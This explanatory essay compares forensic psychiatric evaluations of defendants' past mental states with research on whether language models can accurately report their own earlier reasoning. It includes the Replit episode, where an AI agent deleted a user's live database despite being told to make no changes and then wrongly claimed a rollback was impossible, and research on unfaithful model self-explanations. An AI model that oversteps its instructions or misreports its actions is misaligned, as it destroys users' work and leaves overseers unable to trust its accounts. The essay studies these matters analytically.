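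She compares his account with what the victim, witnesses and police say, and may ask him to explain any discrepancies. She also looks for records from around the time, such as text messages, a diary, hospital notes, or a blood sample taken at his arrest. The guideline advises her to read or watch the originals rather than rely on summaries. Some records can directly refute a claim, such as sophisticated bank transactions from a period when he says psychosis left him unable to manage his money.

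The voices are harder to check because no witness could have heard them. His claim is more credible if psychiatric records from before the attack describe him becoming violent in response to similar symptoms. But such records show how he tends to behave when he is ill, and he may have attacked the neighbour for another reason, such as a dispute over a parking space. Under the guideline, experts should state the limits of any opinion based only on his history.

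Some defendants may invent or exaggerate symptoms to avoid punishment. Others hide real ones, particularly if they are paranoid, so a denial of symptoms is weak evidence that someone was well. Psychological tests can suggest that a defendant is exaggerating or making a poor effort, but the guideline says they can't reveal his state of mind at the time of the offence. It also says that brain scans, though they may impress a jury, can't show whether he met the legal standard.

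The expert must also consider other explanations. The defendant may have been drunk, which many jurisdictions do not accept as grounds for an insanity defence, or he may have been able to control himself and chosen not to. When the facts are disputed, she may have to give alternative opinions, for instance one that applies if the jury believes the voices began before he started drinking and another if it doesn't. Her report should list the information she couldn't obtain. If she can't reach an opinion, she should say so, and might add what further evidence would help. According to the guideline, following it does not ensure an accurate result.

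### When the defendant says he can't remember

Some defendants say they can't remember the crime, which leaves the expert with no account to check against other evidence. Jelicic (2018), in *Testing Claims of Crime-Related Amnesia*, estimates that 20 to 30% of people who commit violent crimes claim to have forgotten them. The usual explanations are that heavy drinking, drugs or a head injury stopped the brain from storing the memory, that extreme emotion during the crime made the memory hard to retrieve in a calmer state, or that the defendant is lying.

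Jelicic doubts that the second explanation accounts for many cases, because strong emotion generally improves memory. Passengers on a transatlantic flight that nearly ditched in the sea remembered it very well a few years later. Yet in a Norwegian survey, 39% of psychiatrists and psychologists who served as expert witnesses thought that murderers who claim amnesia are telling the truth. The figure was the same in an earlier survey of the general public.

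Experts can be fooled. At the Nuremberg trials, several psychiatrists agreed that the Nazi politician Rudolf Hess had really lost his memory. Some weeks later, after realising that amnesia prevented him from answering the charges, he announced that he had been pretending. The evidence that the psychiatrists were wrong was another self-report, and Hess now had a reason to seem well.

When a defendant claims amnesia, an expert should first look for a physical cause. An alcoholic blackout, for example, is plausible only if the defendant's blood alcohol was above about 0.25%. Real amnesia tends to begin and end gradually, leave scattered memories, and shrink over time. But many offenders have had head injuries, so they may know from experience how to imitate these features.

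Experts also use standard tests, such as the Test of Memory Malingering, in which the defendant looks at 50 simple drawings and then has to recognise them. Patients with real brain disorders do well, so a score below 45 on the later trials suggests faking. The test can catch someone who pretends to have a bad memory in general, but it is little help with a man who says only that he was too drunk to remember that night.

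If someone claims not to remember a crime, the expert can write questions about it, each with two equally plausible answers. A person who remembers nothing should get about half of them right by guessing, so someone who gets far fewer right probably knows the answers and is avoiding them.

Jelicic describes Randy, a 29-year-old who said he had no memory of stabbing his girlfriend. He had taken no alcohol or drugs. Forensic scientists in the Netherlands reconstructed the stabbing from physical evidence, and nobody told him or his lawyer what they had found, so an expert could test him with questions such as how many of the wounds were in her chest and how many in her neck. Ten forensic psychologists first tried to pick the more plausible of two answers to each of 25 questions, and five questions were dropped because their answers were not equally plausible. Randy got 14 of the remaining 20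 wrong.

A person guessing at random would get at least 14 wrong 5.8% of the time, so this is the probability of such a bad score if the amnesia is genuine. Jelicic concludes that there was a less than 6% chance that the amnesia was genuine, but this doesn't follow, because that chance also depends on the probability of such a score if the amnesia is feigned and on the prior probability that it is genuine.

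Suppose half of all liars would score this badly, and half of 1,000 defendants like Randy have genuine amnesia. About 29 of the 500 genuine cases and 250 of the 500 liars would get at least 14 wrong, so about 10% of the people with such scores would be telling the truth. If 800 of the 1,000 had genuine amnesia, perhaps because they had all been extremely drunk, that share would be about 32%. Other evidence also counted against Randy, including a high score on a questionnaire about improbable symptoms. The court did not believe him and sentenced him to 12 years in prison.

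A liar can pass this test by answering at random, so a normal score is weak evidence that the amnesia is real. Even a very bad score shows only that the defendant remembers something about the crime, not what he was thinking when he committed it. Lying about amnesia may also destroy some of the evidence, since experiments cited in *Feigning Amnesia Moderately Impairs Memory for a Mock Crime Video* found that people who pretend to have forgotten an event later remember it less well.

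### The Rogers scales

Most experts weigh all this evidence informally, but the Rogers Criminal Responsibility Assessment Scales (R-CRAS), published in 1984, divide the judgement into steps. The expert first rates 25 items from 0 (no information) to 6 (extreme severity), according to *Structured instruments for insanity defense evaluations* (Parmigiani, Mandarelli and colleagues, 2023). The items cover the reliability of the defendant's account, signs of brain disorder, mental illness, and the defendant's control over his thinking and behaviour. The expert then applies a decision model to these ratings to reach an opinion on whether the defendant was sane or insane.

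Researchers first tried the scales on ten written cases, then on 25 real defendants, and later on 48 more. Agreement on the final opinion was good, with a kappa of 0.77, where 0 is no better than chance and 1 is perfect agreement. The page from the publisher PAR, *Rogers Criminal Responsibility Assessment Scales*, gives a kappa of 0.81 for decisions but an average reliability of only 0.58 for the individual ratings. These are different statistics, but they suggest that experts may agree more about the conclusion than about the observations meant to support it.

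The studies compared the results with the opinions of other forensic experts. Parmigiani and colleagues point out that nothing like a laboratory test exists to show whether an opinion about sanity is correct. A Chinese scale based on the R-CRAS reportedly classified 88.9% of defendants "correctly", but this apparently means that it put them in the same category as the psychiatrists had. The R-CRAS may still stop an expert from overlooking something, though experts rarely use such instruments.

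### How often independent experts agree

Hawaii is a good place to measure agreement because its courts appoint three experts to evaluate the same defendant independently in felony cases. In *How reliable are forensic evaluations of legal sanity?*, Gowensmith, Murrie and Boccaccini (2013) examined 483 reports on 165 defendants and found that the experts were unanimous in 55.1% of cases. All three considered the defendant sane in 38% of cases and insane in 17%, according to the same researchers' article in The Jury Expert, *Forensic Mental Health Evaluations* (2013). Experts who guessed at random, but called defendants sane as often as these experts did, would have been unanimous in 31% of cases.

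We can work out a minimum error rate from these figures without knowing the truth about any defendant. When three experts split two to one, at least one must be wrong, assuming that the question has a right answer. This happened in about 45% of cases, so at least 15% of the opinions were wrong. Some of the unanimous opinions may be wrong too. Experts who called every defendant sane would always agree, and all three experts in a case may have believed the same convincing liar or relied on the same mistaken police report.

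Experts can also agree more often for reasons unrelated to accuracy. Fukunaga, Pasewark and colleagues (1981), in *Insanity Plea*, found that experts were unanimous in 92% of 355 earlier cases in Hawaii. Experts were then free to discuss their findings before reporting to the court. Other differences between the studies may also have contributed. For example, the earlier study included cases with only two experts.

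In the 2013 study, experts disagreed more often when the defendant had been under the influence of drink or drugs. They agreed more often if they all diagnosed a psychotic disorder or if the defendant had been in a psychiatric hospital shortly before the offence. Judges followed the majority in 91% of cases, but this doesn't show that the majority was right, because the judges relied on the experts' reports.

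Forensic experts disagree about defendants' present condition as well as their past state of mind. *Improving Criminal Responsibility Determinations Using Structured Professional Judgment* (Acklin and Velasquez, 2021) cites a review of studies in which agreement between experts (kappa) was 0.41 for sanity at the time of the offence and 0.49 for current fitness to stand trial. The two questions differ in more than timing, but much of the disagreement about sanity would probably remain even if experts could examine people at the moment of the crime.

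Experts' predictions are easier to check than their judgments about what a defendant knew at the time of the act, because later events can show whether a prediction was right. The Hawaii researchers also followed 43 patients whom courts had released from hospital after an insanity verdict. When the experts had agreed that the patient was ready, 10 of 29 patients (34.5%) were back in hospital within three years, compared with 10 of 14 (71.4%) when they had disagreed. The sample is small, but the results suggest that disagreement is a useful warning.

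### What an expert may tell the jury

Experts may disagree even when they accept much the same facts. In March 1981, John Hinckley shot President Reagan and three other people. The legal question was whether he had substantial capacity to "appreciate" that this was wrong. The psychiatrist William Carpenter testified that Hinckley appreciated only intellectually that it was illegal, and that his wish to die and his fixation on the actress Jodie Foster outweighed this emotionally. Park Dietz, another psychiatrist, relied on Hinckley's conduct. Hinckley had studied assassinations, chosen easily concealed guns, and misled his family about his travels. The lawyers disagreed about whether "appreciate" includes emotional understanding, which more evidence about Hinckley's mind could not have settled.

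The jury found him not guilty by reason of insanity, which outraged the public. Congress responded in 1984 by narrowing the federal insanity test. The test no longer excused defendants who were unable to control themselves, because it was too hard to prove reliably that someone was unable rather than unwilling. According to the National Law Review's *Junk Science or Relevant Evidence*, the verdict also led to Federal Rule of Evidence 704(b). This rule forbids expert witnesses in criminal trials to say whether the defendant had a mental state that is part of the definition of the crime or of a defence. A psychiatrist in a federal court can therefore describe a defendant's illness and its usual effects, but can't tell the jury that he was unable to appreciate that his act was wrong.

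The Supreme Court interpreted the rule narrowly in a drug-smuggling case. *Expert Witness Testimony That Addresses General Mental States* recounts that border officers found 54 pounds of methamphetamine hidden in Delilah Diaz's car. She said she hadn't known it was there, and the prosecution had to prove that she had. Its expert testified that most couriers know they are carrying drugs. In *Diaz v. United States* (2024), the majority held that this was not an opinion about Diaz herself, since she might not be like most couriers. SCOTUSblog's *Diaz v. United States* records a six-to-three vote, with Justices Sotomayor and Kagan joining Justice Gorsuch's dissent.

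The expert had in effect given the jury a prior probability that Diaz knew about the drugs. This can be legitimate evidence, but estimating it requires knowing how many couriers were unaware of what they carried. Couriers who say they were unaware have an obvious motive to lie, so the rate is hard to establish for the same reason that Diaz's own denial is hard to assess.

In Italy and the Netherlands, by contrast, courts ask experts directly about a defendant's responsibility. Dutch courts do this even though Dutch law doesn't define insanity.

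### Whether experts claim too much

Acklin and Velasquez argue that the way experts usually form these opinions leads to a high level of error. They point out that under the AAPL guideline, experts should consider how far the illness and its relationship to the crime meet the legal standard, but the guideline gives no method for doing so. Experts also tend to notice bias in their colleagues more than in themselves, and many think that willpower can correct it. Outside Hawaii's system, where the court appoints all three experts, they also tend to favour the side that hired them. Even the initial diagnosis may be unreliable, since researchers had measured agreement for only 20 of the 347 disorders in the standard American manual.

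Acklin and Velasquez want experts to use structured interviews and checklists, and to test the evidence against competing explanations. For the man who attacked his neighbour, the explanations might be that he obeyed voices, that he was drunk, or that he was angry and invented the voices later. The evidence that structure improves accuracy comes largely from predicting violence, where researchers can check the predictions against who is violent later. It is reasonable to expect structure to make opinions about sanity more consistent too, but researchers have no similar way to check whether those opinions are correct.

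In The Jury Expert, the Hawaii researchers reply that agreement was well above chance and that expecting unanimity about a past mental state is unrealistic. They recommend that lawyers ask experts to show how they reached their opinions, because the data and reasoning matter more than the conclusion.

The experts agreed more often than chance would predict, so they weren't just guessing. But this shows only that they were responding to something in common, which could have been the defendant's own story. They agreed more often about people who had recently been in a psychiatric hospital, and other doctors had seen those people before the crime, when they had no crime to excuse. That is a good reason to believe an expert who says that a man was ill when he attacked his neighbour, but a much weaker reason to believe her if she adds that he didn't know at that moment that it was wrong.

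## What can a language model draw on when asked about its earlier reasoning?

A language model keeps no running memory from one answer to the next, unlike a defendant, who comes to a forensic interview with whatever he remembers of the crime. The model has the numbers fixed during training and the text in its context, and it computes everything else from these. OpenAI's developer guide *Conversation state* describes each request to a model as independent and stateless. Earlier messages affect the answer only if the developer's software or OpenAI's servers send them again with the new question.

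So when a member of the research group asks the agent why it deleted the measurements, its answer can come from only a few places:

- the visible transcript, which includes the user's messages, the agent's commands and the output of those commands
- its earlier chain of thought, if that text is still in the context
- a summary that has replaced part of the conversation
- the internal values that the model computes over all this text
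- what training taught it about language models, about itself, and about how people explain their mistakes

The internal values are long lists of numbers. A transformer processes each token in a series of layers, and each layer produces one of these lists for that token. Through an operation called attention, a layer can also read the lists that the layer below it produced for earlier tokens. The numbers for the 500th token depend only on the first 500 tokens, so nothing the user writes later changes them. Running the same model on the same text again produces the same numbers, apart from tiny rounding differences. When the agent explains the deletion, it can therefore read some of what it computed while writing the command, even if no words in the context mention it.

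This access has limits. If the model worked something out only in its last few layers just before writing the command, only those layers can read it now, which leaves few steps for turning it into words. The random draw that picks each token also happens outside the model. If the model gave deleting the file a probability of 60% and asking the user 40%, then it deleted the file partly because the draw happened to pick that option, and the transcript doesn't show how close the two probabilities were.

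The agent can produce an answer from its training alone. Its training text contains many examples of people explaining their mistakes, so it can easily say "I took it for a leftover copy" about any deleted file with "old" in its name.

### When the earlier reasoning stays in the context

Whether a model can still read its earlier chain of thought depends mostly on what the company's software keeps between turns, where a turn is one user message and everything the model does in response. Until recently, the software usually dropped the reasoning. OpenAI's *Reasoning models*, a guide from when GPT-5.5 was the company's main model, describes carrying over the user's messages and the model's answers but discarding the reasoning.

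Under that rule, asking the question could remove the best evidence from the model's context. An agent working through a long task could see its earlier reasoning from one command to the next, because all of it belonged to the same turn. When the user asked "Why did you delete it?", a new turn began, and the reasoning behind the deletion dropped out of the context.

OpenAI's current guide lists the old behaviour as the default only for models released before GPT-5.6. The GPT-5.6 models see whatever reasoning is available from earlier turns. Anthropic has made a similar change for its Claude models. According to its *Extended thinking*, the software removed earlier reasoning for Sonnet 4.5, Haiku 4.5 and older models, but keeps it for Opus 4.5 and for models numbered 4.6 and higher.

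There are many exceptions. OpenAI removes earlier reasoning if a conversation moves to another model family or to a less capable model. Starting with GPT-6.2, it also removes reasoning if someone has edited an earlier part of the conversation. Anthropic's *Preserved thinking* describes a similar check on Claude Fable 5.1, which rejects a request with an altered history or, if the developer prefers, drops the affected reasoning. Anthropic says the check is meant to stop people from replaying reasoning under different and possibly hostile instructions. An investigator who edits a transcript before questioning the model might therefore lose the reasoning she wants to ask about.

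Reasoning can also be lost during long tasks, when the conversation outgrows the model's context window. Developers then often replace the conversation with a summary, a step they call compaction. In the simple form that Anthropic recommends, the next request contains only the summary and the new instruction, so none of the earlier reasoning remains. If the agent wrote the summary, it is an earlier self-report. Suppose it reads "removed an outdated duplicate from the results folder". When the research group asks about the deletion, the agent can repeat this accurately, but if the summary gave the wrong reason, the agent can't check it against the original reasoning.

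The person asking usually can't read the reasoning. OpenAI doesn't release the text, though developers can request a summary. Anthropic hides the text by default on Claude 5 and later models, and also offers a summary. An answer that seems to show privileged access may therefore come from text that the questioner hasn't seen.

A developer can at least check what was in the model's context when it answered. OpenAI's responses show whether the model could use reasoning from earlier turns, and the software can list which pieces it removed and why. Anthropic offers a similar list. Anyone relying on an agent's explanation should save this information along with the answer.

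### Four situations

The table shows which sources remain in four common situations.

| Situation | Visible transcript | Earlier chain of thought | Internal values from the time | Training |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Same conversation, reasoning kept | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Same conversation, reasoning removed | Yes, unless a summary replaced it | No, or only a summary | Only for text before the first gap | Yes |
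| New conversation | Only if someone pastes it in | Only if someone pastes it in | No | Yes |
| Different model version | Yes | Sometimes | No | Yes, but the new model's |

If the conversation is intact and the software has kept the reasoning, the agent has the most evidence it can have about its earlier reasoning. It can check whether its chain of thought called the file a copy, and it can read the internal values behind the command.

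Removing the reasoning from the text also removes its traces from the model's computation. When the agent wrote the deletion command, its chain of thought was part of the preceding text, so the numbers it computed for the command reflected that reasoning. Once the software has removed the chain of thought, the model computes new numbers for the command from a text in which it directly follows the user's request. This leaves the agent in nearly the same position as an engineer reading the log. Its one advantage is that the same model may go through the same considerations again when it rereads the request. An answer reached that way could well be right, but it would be an inference, like the driver's if she pictured the junction again and worked out what she must have thought.

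In a new conversation, the model has only its training to draw on, unless the product adds notes from earlier chats. *ChatGPT will apologize for anything*, a post on the blog AI Weirdness, describes new conversations in which the writer complained about advice ChatGPT had never given, such as trading a cow for three beans. ChatGPT apologised each time. When she complained that it had told her to plant radishes too late, it explained that it had given her generic timing better suited to tomatoes or beans. The explanation was specific and sensible, but the reasoning it described never took place. Someone who really had received bad advice would have no way to tell such an explanation from a true one.

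A different model version can read the transcript, but the internal values it computes from it may not resemble its predecessor's. It therefore explains the earlier reasoning as an outside observer, even if it writes "I". Sometimes it also has the predecessor's written reasoning. Anthropic's *Release notes* state that a conversation moved onto Claude Fable 5.2 keeps the reasoning of other Claude models, but that one moved from Fable 5.2 to an older model loses Fable 5.2's reasoning. Users may not notice such a switch, since some services send requests to whichever model is available. The research group should check that the model explaining the deletion is the one that carried it out.

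### The Replit and Grok episodes

Two episodes from 2025 made many people aware of the problem. In July, the investor Jason Lemkin was building an app with Replit's AI agent when the agent deleted his live database, although he had told it not to make any changes. The agent said it had panicked. It also said he couldn't restore the data by rolling the database back to an earlier state, but the rollback worked when he tried it.

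The agent's claim about the rollback had little to do with its own reasoning. Whether a rollback works depends on how Replit built its service, and unless that information was in the context, the agent could only go by how databases usually work. "I panicked" is a claim about the agent itself, and something inside the model could conceivably correspond to it. But human engineers write similar things after accidents, so training alone would make it a likely answer.

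In August, the social network X briefly suspended the account of Grok, a chatbot made by Elon Musk's company xAI. When the account came back, users asked Grok what had happened, and it gave several inconsistent reasons, including a technical fault and its having accused Israel and the United States of genocide in Gaza. Some news reports treated these answers as an explanation, but Musk said that the suspension was a mistake and that Grok didn't know why it had happened. X had made the decision, so even perfect access to its own workings wouldn't have helped Grok explain it.

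### A choice that nobody made

In these episodes, the model was at least explaining something that had happened. In *Role-Play with Large Language Models*, Shanahan, McDonell and Reynolds (2023) describe a case where a model reports a thought that never occurred. A user asks a chatbot to think of an object without naming it, then tries to guess it with yes-or-no questions. A human player would choose an object and stick to it, but Shanahan and colleagues argue that the chatbot makes up each answer to fit the ones before it. If the user gives up and asks what the object was, the chatbot names something that fits all its answers, though it may not have chosen that object, or any other, until then.

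The evidence is a test that anyone can do if the program has a button to regenerate an answer. When asked again at the same point, the chatbot sometimes names a different object that fits equally well. This rules out the possibility that it chose one object at the start and is now reliably reporting that choice. Getting the same answer every time would prove much less, because the chatbot might always favour the same object when it finally has to name one.

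*Demystifying the oracle* (2026) compares the chatbot's behaviour to a "surprise version" of the game that the physicist John Archibald Wheeler described. In that version, the players secretly agree not to choose a word, and each gives an answer compatible with the earlier ones. The guesser ends up with a word that nobody had picked beforehand.

Huang, Sun and colleagues (2025), in *On the Failure of Latent State Persistence in Large Language Models*, tested whether language models can choose a number without stating it. They told 17 models to think of a whole number from 1 to 10, then asked in separate trials whether it was 1, whether it was 2, and so on, 200 times for each number. If a model chooses a number and answers honestly, its rates of answering yes to the ten questions must add up to 1. For eleven models, they added up to less than 0.05. These models answered no to nearly every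 question, which is the most likely answer to each question on its own but can't be right for all ten. When models did answer yes, it was most often to 7.

A total near 1 doesn't show that a model made a choice. One version of GPT-4o had a total of 1.085 when asked to choose from ten numbers, but 2.18 with three numbers and 0.08 with twenty.

Huang and colleagues also had two models answer up to 250 questions comparing a secret object with others, such as whether it was heavier than an elephant. GPT-4o mini contradicted itself in all 200 games, after about 41 questions on average, and GPT-4o did so in 86.5%. Huang and colleagues take this as evidence that the models had no fixed object in mind. But when they reminded GPT-4o of the object at every question and gave it the correct rankings of all the objects, it still contradicted itself in 72.5% of games. A missing object therefore doesn't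 seem necessary to explain most of the contradictions, and the number game is better evidence that the models had nothing fixed in mind.

A model could easily avoid the problem in the guessing game by writing the object down in a monologue that the user doesn't see, as Shanahan and colleagues mention in a footnote. In *LLMs Can't Play Hangman*, Baldelli, Zouaq and colleagues (2026) tested this with four models that had to choose a secret word. After four turns, they copied the conversation several times. They asked the model to reveal its word in one copy, and in each of the others they asked whether the word was a particular candidate that fitted the letters so far. A model passed if it said yes to the word it had revealed and no to the rest.

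The models passed in 2% to 12% of games when the researchers discarded the reasoning between turns, and in 82% to 98% when it stayed in the context. Keeping the reasoning helped less when the model had to play a patient with a secret illness for a medical student to diagnose. Pass rates there ranged from 16% to 82%, so having a record doesn't guarantee that a model will use it properly.

Baldelli and colleagues also offer a proof that a model that sees only the public conversation can't both keep a secret word and answer consistently. Suppose the letters so far fit both "cat" and "hat", and the player guesses C. The right answer is yes if the word is "cat" and no if it is "hat". But the conversation is the same in both cases, so the model must have the same probability of answering yes.

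This works against a model that picks a word at random and tries to stick to it, but not against one that always picks "cat" when a conversation opens this way. Such a model could recompute its choice from the opening at every turn and answer every question correctly without ever writing the choice down. So a model can in principle hold a choice in its internal values alone, although the models in these experiments apparently almost never did.

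The agent's claims about what it considered may be like the object in the game. A claim such as "I thought about asking you first" may fit everything in the transcript and still be something the model came up with only when asked. The research group could regenerate the answer a few times, since conflicting answers would reveal an error, as they did with Regnault's thermometers.

### How a model says it adds

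In 2025, Anthropic's researchers compared a model's explanation with what they could trace of its calculation. They asked Claude 3.5 Haiku to add 36 and 59. The model used two paths at once, one that estimated the sum and another that worked out the last digit exactly, and combined them to get 95. When the researchers asked how it had got the answer, it said it had added the ones, carried the 1 and added the tens.

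The model's explanation describes the way children learn to add at school, which is also how nearly everyone explains a sum in writing. The model had learned to calculate and to explain calculations separately, and nothing in its training required the two to match. An outside observer would have given the same explanation without looking at the model, as in Nisbett and Wilson's experiments. The explanation might have been true if the model had written out its working digit by digit before answering.

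The researchers traced the calculation in a simplified stand-in for the model, which captures only part of what the original does, so they may have missed something. But the model's explanation would be faithful only if the model had also used the school method.

### Whether a model can explain itself at all

In *Large Language Models Cannot Explain Themselves*, Sarkar (2024) goes further and argues that such explanations can't work. When a user asks a model to explain its output, the model runs again and predicts more tokens. It does not look back at the process that produced the first output. If it has no information about that process, its explanation can't reflect the process, even inaccurately. Asking for the answer and the explanation in a single message makes no difference. Sarkar calls these explanations "exoplanations" because they come from outside the process they are supposed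 to describe. He wants chatbots to warn users that they can't explain their own behaviour, and to offer arguments for and against their answers instead.

A language model's explanation of its earlier reasoning is just more output, and its confident tone is not evidence that it is true. But a person's explanation of a choice is also just more brain activity, and it could still be true if the earlier activity influenced it. A model's earlier computation can influence its explanation too. The model produces its answer and its explanation in separate steps, but the later steps can use the numbers computed in the earlier ones, as long as the same model still has the same text.

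Sarkar also sets a demanding standard, since he has in mind explanations that refer to a model's training data, parameters or internal activity. The research group would be satisfied to learn that the agent thought the file was a copy. If the agent wrote this in its chain of thought, and the chain of thought is still in the context, the agent can report it correctly by reading it. The report is then evidence that the thought occurred, but not that it caused the deletion, and Sarkar's objection is much stronger against the causal claim.

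Anthropic's *Signs of introspection in large language models* (2025) describes an experiment on whether a model uses its earlier internal activations when it talks about what it did. The researchers asked Claude Opus 4.1 what came to mind when it read a sentence about a crooked painting, but wrote the first word of its answer, "bread", themselves. When they then asked whether it had meant to say that, it typically apologised and called the word an accident. The model could have worked this out from the transcript, since bread has nothing to do with paintings.

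They then repeated the experiment with one change. They had already recorded the pattern of internal values that represents bread in this model, and they now added it to the values for the text before the word. This time, the model accepted the word as its own and said it had been thinking of a short story in which "bread" came after a line about a crooked painting.

Anthropic concludes that the model was checking what it had intended to say. A more modest interpretation is that the added pattern made bread seem to belong in the conversation. On either interpretation, the answer changed while the transcript stayed the same, so the model wasn't relying on the transcript alone. This seems a good reply to Sarkar, because it shows that at least some information about earlier processing can reach the later answer.

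The experiment gives little reason to trust such answers, though. The model had never intended to say "bread", so its access to its internal values led it to a false report, and it also made up the short story. Anthropic calls this capacity highly unreliable and suspects that the model only compares the word it had predicted with the word that appeared. A mechanism that narrow might let the agent report whether it had meant to write the deletion command, but not why.

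## How often are language models' reports right when the truth is known?

When Anthropic's researchers added the pattern for "bread" to a model's earlier activations, the model gave a different explanation of why it had said the word. So a report can depend on earlier processing. To measure how often it does, researchers need to know the truth from a source other than the model.

Researchers establish the truth by causing what the model will report on or by measuring it. Some insert a known pattern into the model's activations. Others train a model to choose by a rule they have picked, or add a line to a question and see whether the answer changes. A few let the model work as usual and check the log to see what it did. They then ask the model and compare its report with what they know.

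They also need cases where the thing didn't happen, to see how often the model claims it falsely.

### Detecting an inserted concept

Jack Lindsey's *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models* contains the best-known test of this kind. He found the pattern for a word such as "dust" by recording a model's internal values just before it answered "Tell me about dust" and subtracting the average for other words. He then told the model that researchers could inject thoughts into it, and asked whether it detected one and what it was about. On some trials he added the pattern to the model's internal values while it read the question and answered.

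A second model judged the answers. An answer counted as a success only if it was coherent, named the right concept, and said yes before the word for that concept appeared. The last condition matters because a model with the "dust" pattern in it tends to start writing about dust, and could then infer the pattern from its own text.

Claude Opus 4.1 succeeded about 20% of the time at the injection depth and strength that worked best. On 100 trials without an injection, none of the nine publicly released Claude models claimed to detect anything. Zero out of 100 is compatible with a true false-positive rate of up to about 3%, so a reported detection is probably at least 7 times as likely with an injection as without one. The absence of a report is much less informative. If half of all trials contained an injection, it would lower the probability of one only from 50% to about 44%.

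In one odd failure, the model said it detected nothing when "ocean" was injected, but added that the ocean remained calm. The model did far worse when nobody explained the experiment to it. When it was asked only whether it was experiencing anything unusual, it gave answers suggesting awareness of the injected concept in 2 of 50 trials. An investigator who doesn't know what influenced a model is closer to this situation, because she can't tell it what to look for.

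Lindsey ran the forced-word test ("bread" in the example) on 50 pairs of sentences and words. He confirmed that adding the forced word's pattern before the word appeared made the model accept it more often than adding an unrelated word's pattern did. Adding the pattern afterward had no similar effect, so the model's answer depended on its internal values before the word appeared. This test worked best slightly over halfway through the model's layers, while the injected-thought test worked best about two-thirds of the way through. He concludes that the tests involve several separate mechanisms. If so, a model that does well on one kind of self-report may do badly on another.

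### Something happened, but what?

Lederman and Mahowald (2026), in *Emergent Introspection in AI is Content-Agnostic*, repeated the injection test with 821 concepts on two large open-weight models, Qwen3-235B and Llama 3.1 405B. Depending on the layer, Qwen reported an injection in 4% to 54% of its coherent answers, and Llama in 4% to 32%. Neither model reported one when there was no injection, but there were only 30 such trials for Qwen and 50 for Llama.

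The models were much worse at identifying what the thought was about. Neither named the right concept more than 14% of the time at any layer. Qwen named a specific wrong concept 4,733 times, and 75% of those answers were "apple". "Apple" was also Llama's most common wrong answer. If the models had partly identified the concept, their wrong answers should have been related to it, such as "water" for "ocean". Instead, they seem to have detected that something was unusual and then named whichever concept they produce most readily.

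Lederman and Mahowald also asked questions to which the answer was obviously no. With a concept injected in one of the better layers, Qwen said in 29% of trials that it felt as though it had hands, and in 16% that Donald Trump was injecting thoughts into a cow. It said yes more often when asked whether it had received an injection itself, so a general tendency to say yes doesn't explain all of its correct answers. With injections in many other layers, however, it was just as likely to say that a different model had received one, so a "yes" in those cases is very weak evidence of detection.

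They compare their result to Nisbett and Wilson's account of people, which it closely resembles. A shopper may really prefer one pair of stockings and still make up the reason. If the same holds for the agent that deleted the measurements, its report that "something about that command was off" would deserve more trust than its explanation of what was off.

A denial may also reflect how readily a model answers yes as much as what information it has. In trials where models answered no, Lederman and Mahowald found that the middle layers often favoured "yes" 10 to 1,000 times more strongly than without an injection, and that later layers suppressed this. *Mechanisms of Introspective Awareness* (2026) describes an experiment in which Rivera and Africa improved models' reports with a little extra training in detecting injections. Their best model detected 95.5% of injections and named 71.2% of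 concepts it had not seen in training, with no false alarms.

### An altered mind or an odd question

Anthropic's researchers suggest that a model may detect injections through a mechanism that flags unusual activity, which perhaps developed to catch inconsistencies in ordinary text. In *Can LLMs Introspect?*, Singh, Linzen and Ravfogel (2026) tested whether a model reacts to a strange prompt as it does to an injection, which it should if it detects only that something is strange.

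Singh and colleagues added a condition in which they left the model's internal values alone and wrote in the prompt that the model was obsessed with some concept and related everything to it. Llama 3.1 70B and Gemma 3 27B both passed the original test, detecting a fair number of injections with few false alarms. But when their only options were "injected thought" and "nothing", they also reported an injected thought after the obsession prompt. The researchers then offered a third option, that someone had manipulated the text. Llama performed near chance and mostly chose the injection, while Gemma mostly said that nothing had happened. A third model, Qwen2.5 72B, hardly ever reported anything in either version.

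These results show that a model can pass the original test by correctly saying "something interfered with my thinking" without being able to tell its thinking from what it has just read. Claude wasn't tested, because outsiders can't inject patterns into it, so the results don't show that it would fail.

Singh and colleagues found a similar weakness in a second type of experiment. Ji-An and colleagues had shown a model sentences about everyday conduct, such as telling a crying baby "I loved her" or "I hated her". They labelled each sentence according to the model's internal values as it read the sentence, then gave the model some labelled examples and asked it to predict the label of a new sentence. The model did well, which looked like evidence that it could monitor its internal values.

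However, the labels largely followed whether the conduct was wrong, which anyone can tell from the sentence. When Singh and colleagues made new labels that still came from the internal values but were unrelated to right and wrong, the models' accuracy fell close to what they would have scored by always giving the more common label. In another version of the experiment, about which of two conflicting facts a model favoured, a simple classifier that saw only a representation of two names did about as well as the model or better. For Gemma, the classifier scored 57% on one measure and the model itself 48%.

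Nisbett and Bellows had this problem with the ratings of intelligence. The participants were right, but so were people who had never seen the application.

Ferrara (2026), in *Open-Weight Masked Introspection*, used more controls and got the most negative result. He altered the internal values of eight small models while they answered ordinary benchmark questions, then asked each model whether its computation had changed. He compared the answers with those from unaltered runs. In a random pair of one altered and one unaltered run, a model with perfect reports would always give the altered run the higher score for "something changed", and a model that guesses would do so half the time. The eight models did so in 50.07% of 11,216 pairs.

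However, the models' internal values did contain information about the alterations. In the two models where Ferrara tested this most carefully, a simple classifier reading those values told altered runs from unaltered ones with 95.8% and 75.0% accuracy. A model trained to report such changes got all 200 test trials right, including those with a kind of alteration it had not been trained on. One untrained model gave the same yes-or-no answer every time but was less confident after an alteration. Ferrara concludes that the reporting failure occurs between a model's internal state and its words.

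His models had between 0.5 and 15 billion parameters, while Lederman and Mahowald's had 235 and 405 billion. He also made different alterations and asked different questions. Both results can be right, and we can learn little from either about the largest commercial models of late 2026.

### Reporting trained preferences

Plunkett, Reddy and colleagues (2025) came closer to studying reasons in *Self-Interpretability*, because they asked models about choices rather than injected concepts, which are not reasons for doing anything. The choices were much like those that Morris and colleagues had given people, and Adam Morris worked on both studies.

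The researchers invented 100 characters, each of whom makes one kind of decision. "Macbeth" chooses between condos and "Thor" between refrigerators. For each character, they drew five random weights between −100 and 100, one for each feature of the options, such as ceiling height. A negative weight means the character prefers less of the feature. They then trained GPT-4o and a smaller version, GPT-4o mini, on 50 choices by each character. The weights never appeared in the training text.

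Plunkett and colleagues checked what the models had learned by having them make 5,000 new choices and calculating the weights that best fit those choices. In separate conversations, where the models couldn't look back at their choices, the researchers asked them to imagine making such a choice and report how heavily they were weighing each feature. Common sense couldn't help the models guess the weights, because Macbeth was as likely to want low ceilings as high ones.

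| Correlation between reported weights and the weights behind the choices | GPT-4o | GPT-4o mini |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Before any training on these choices | 0.10 | −0.01 |
| After training on the choices | 0.54 | 0.50 |
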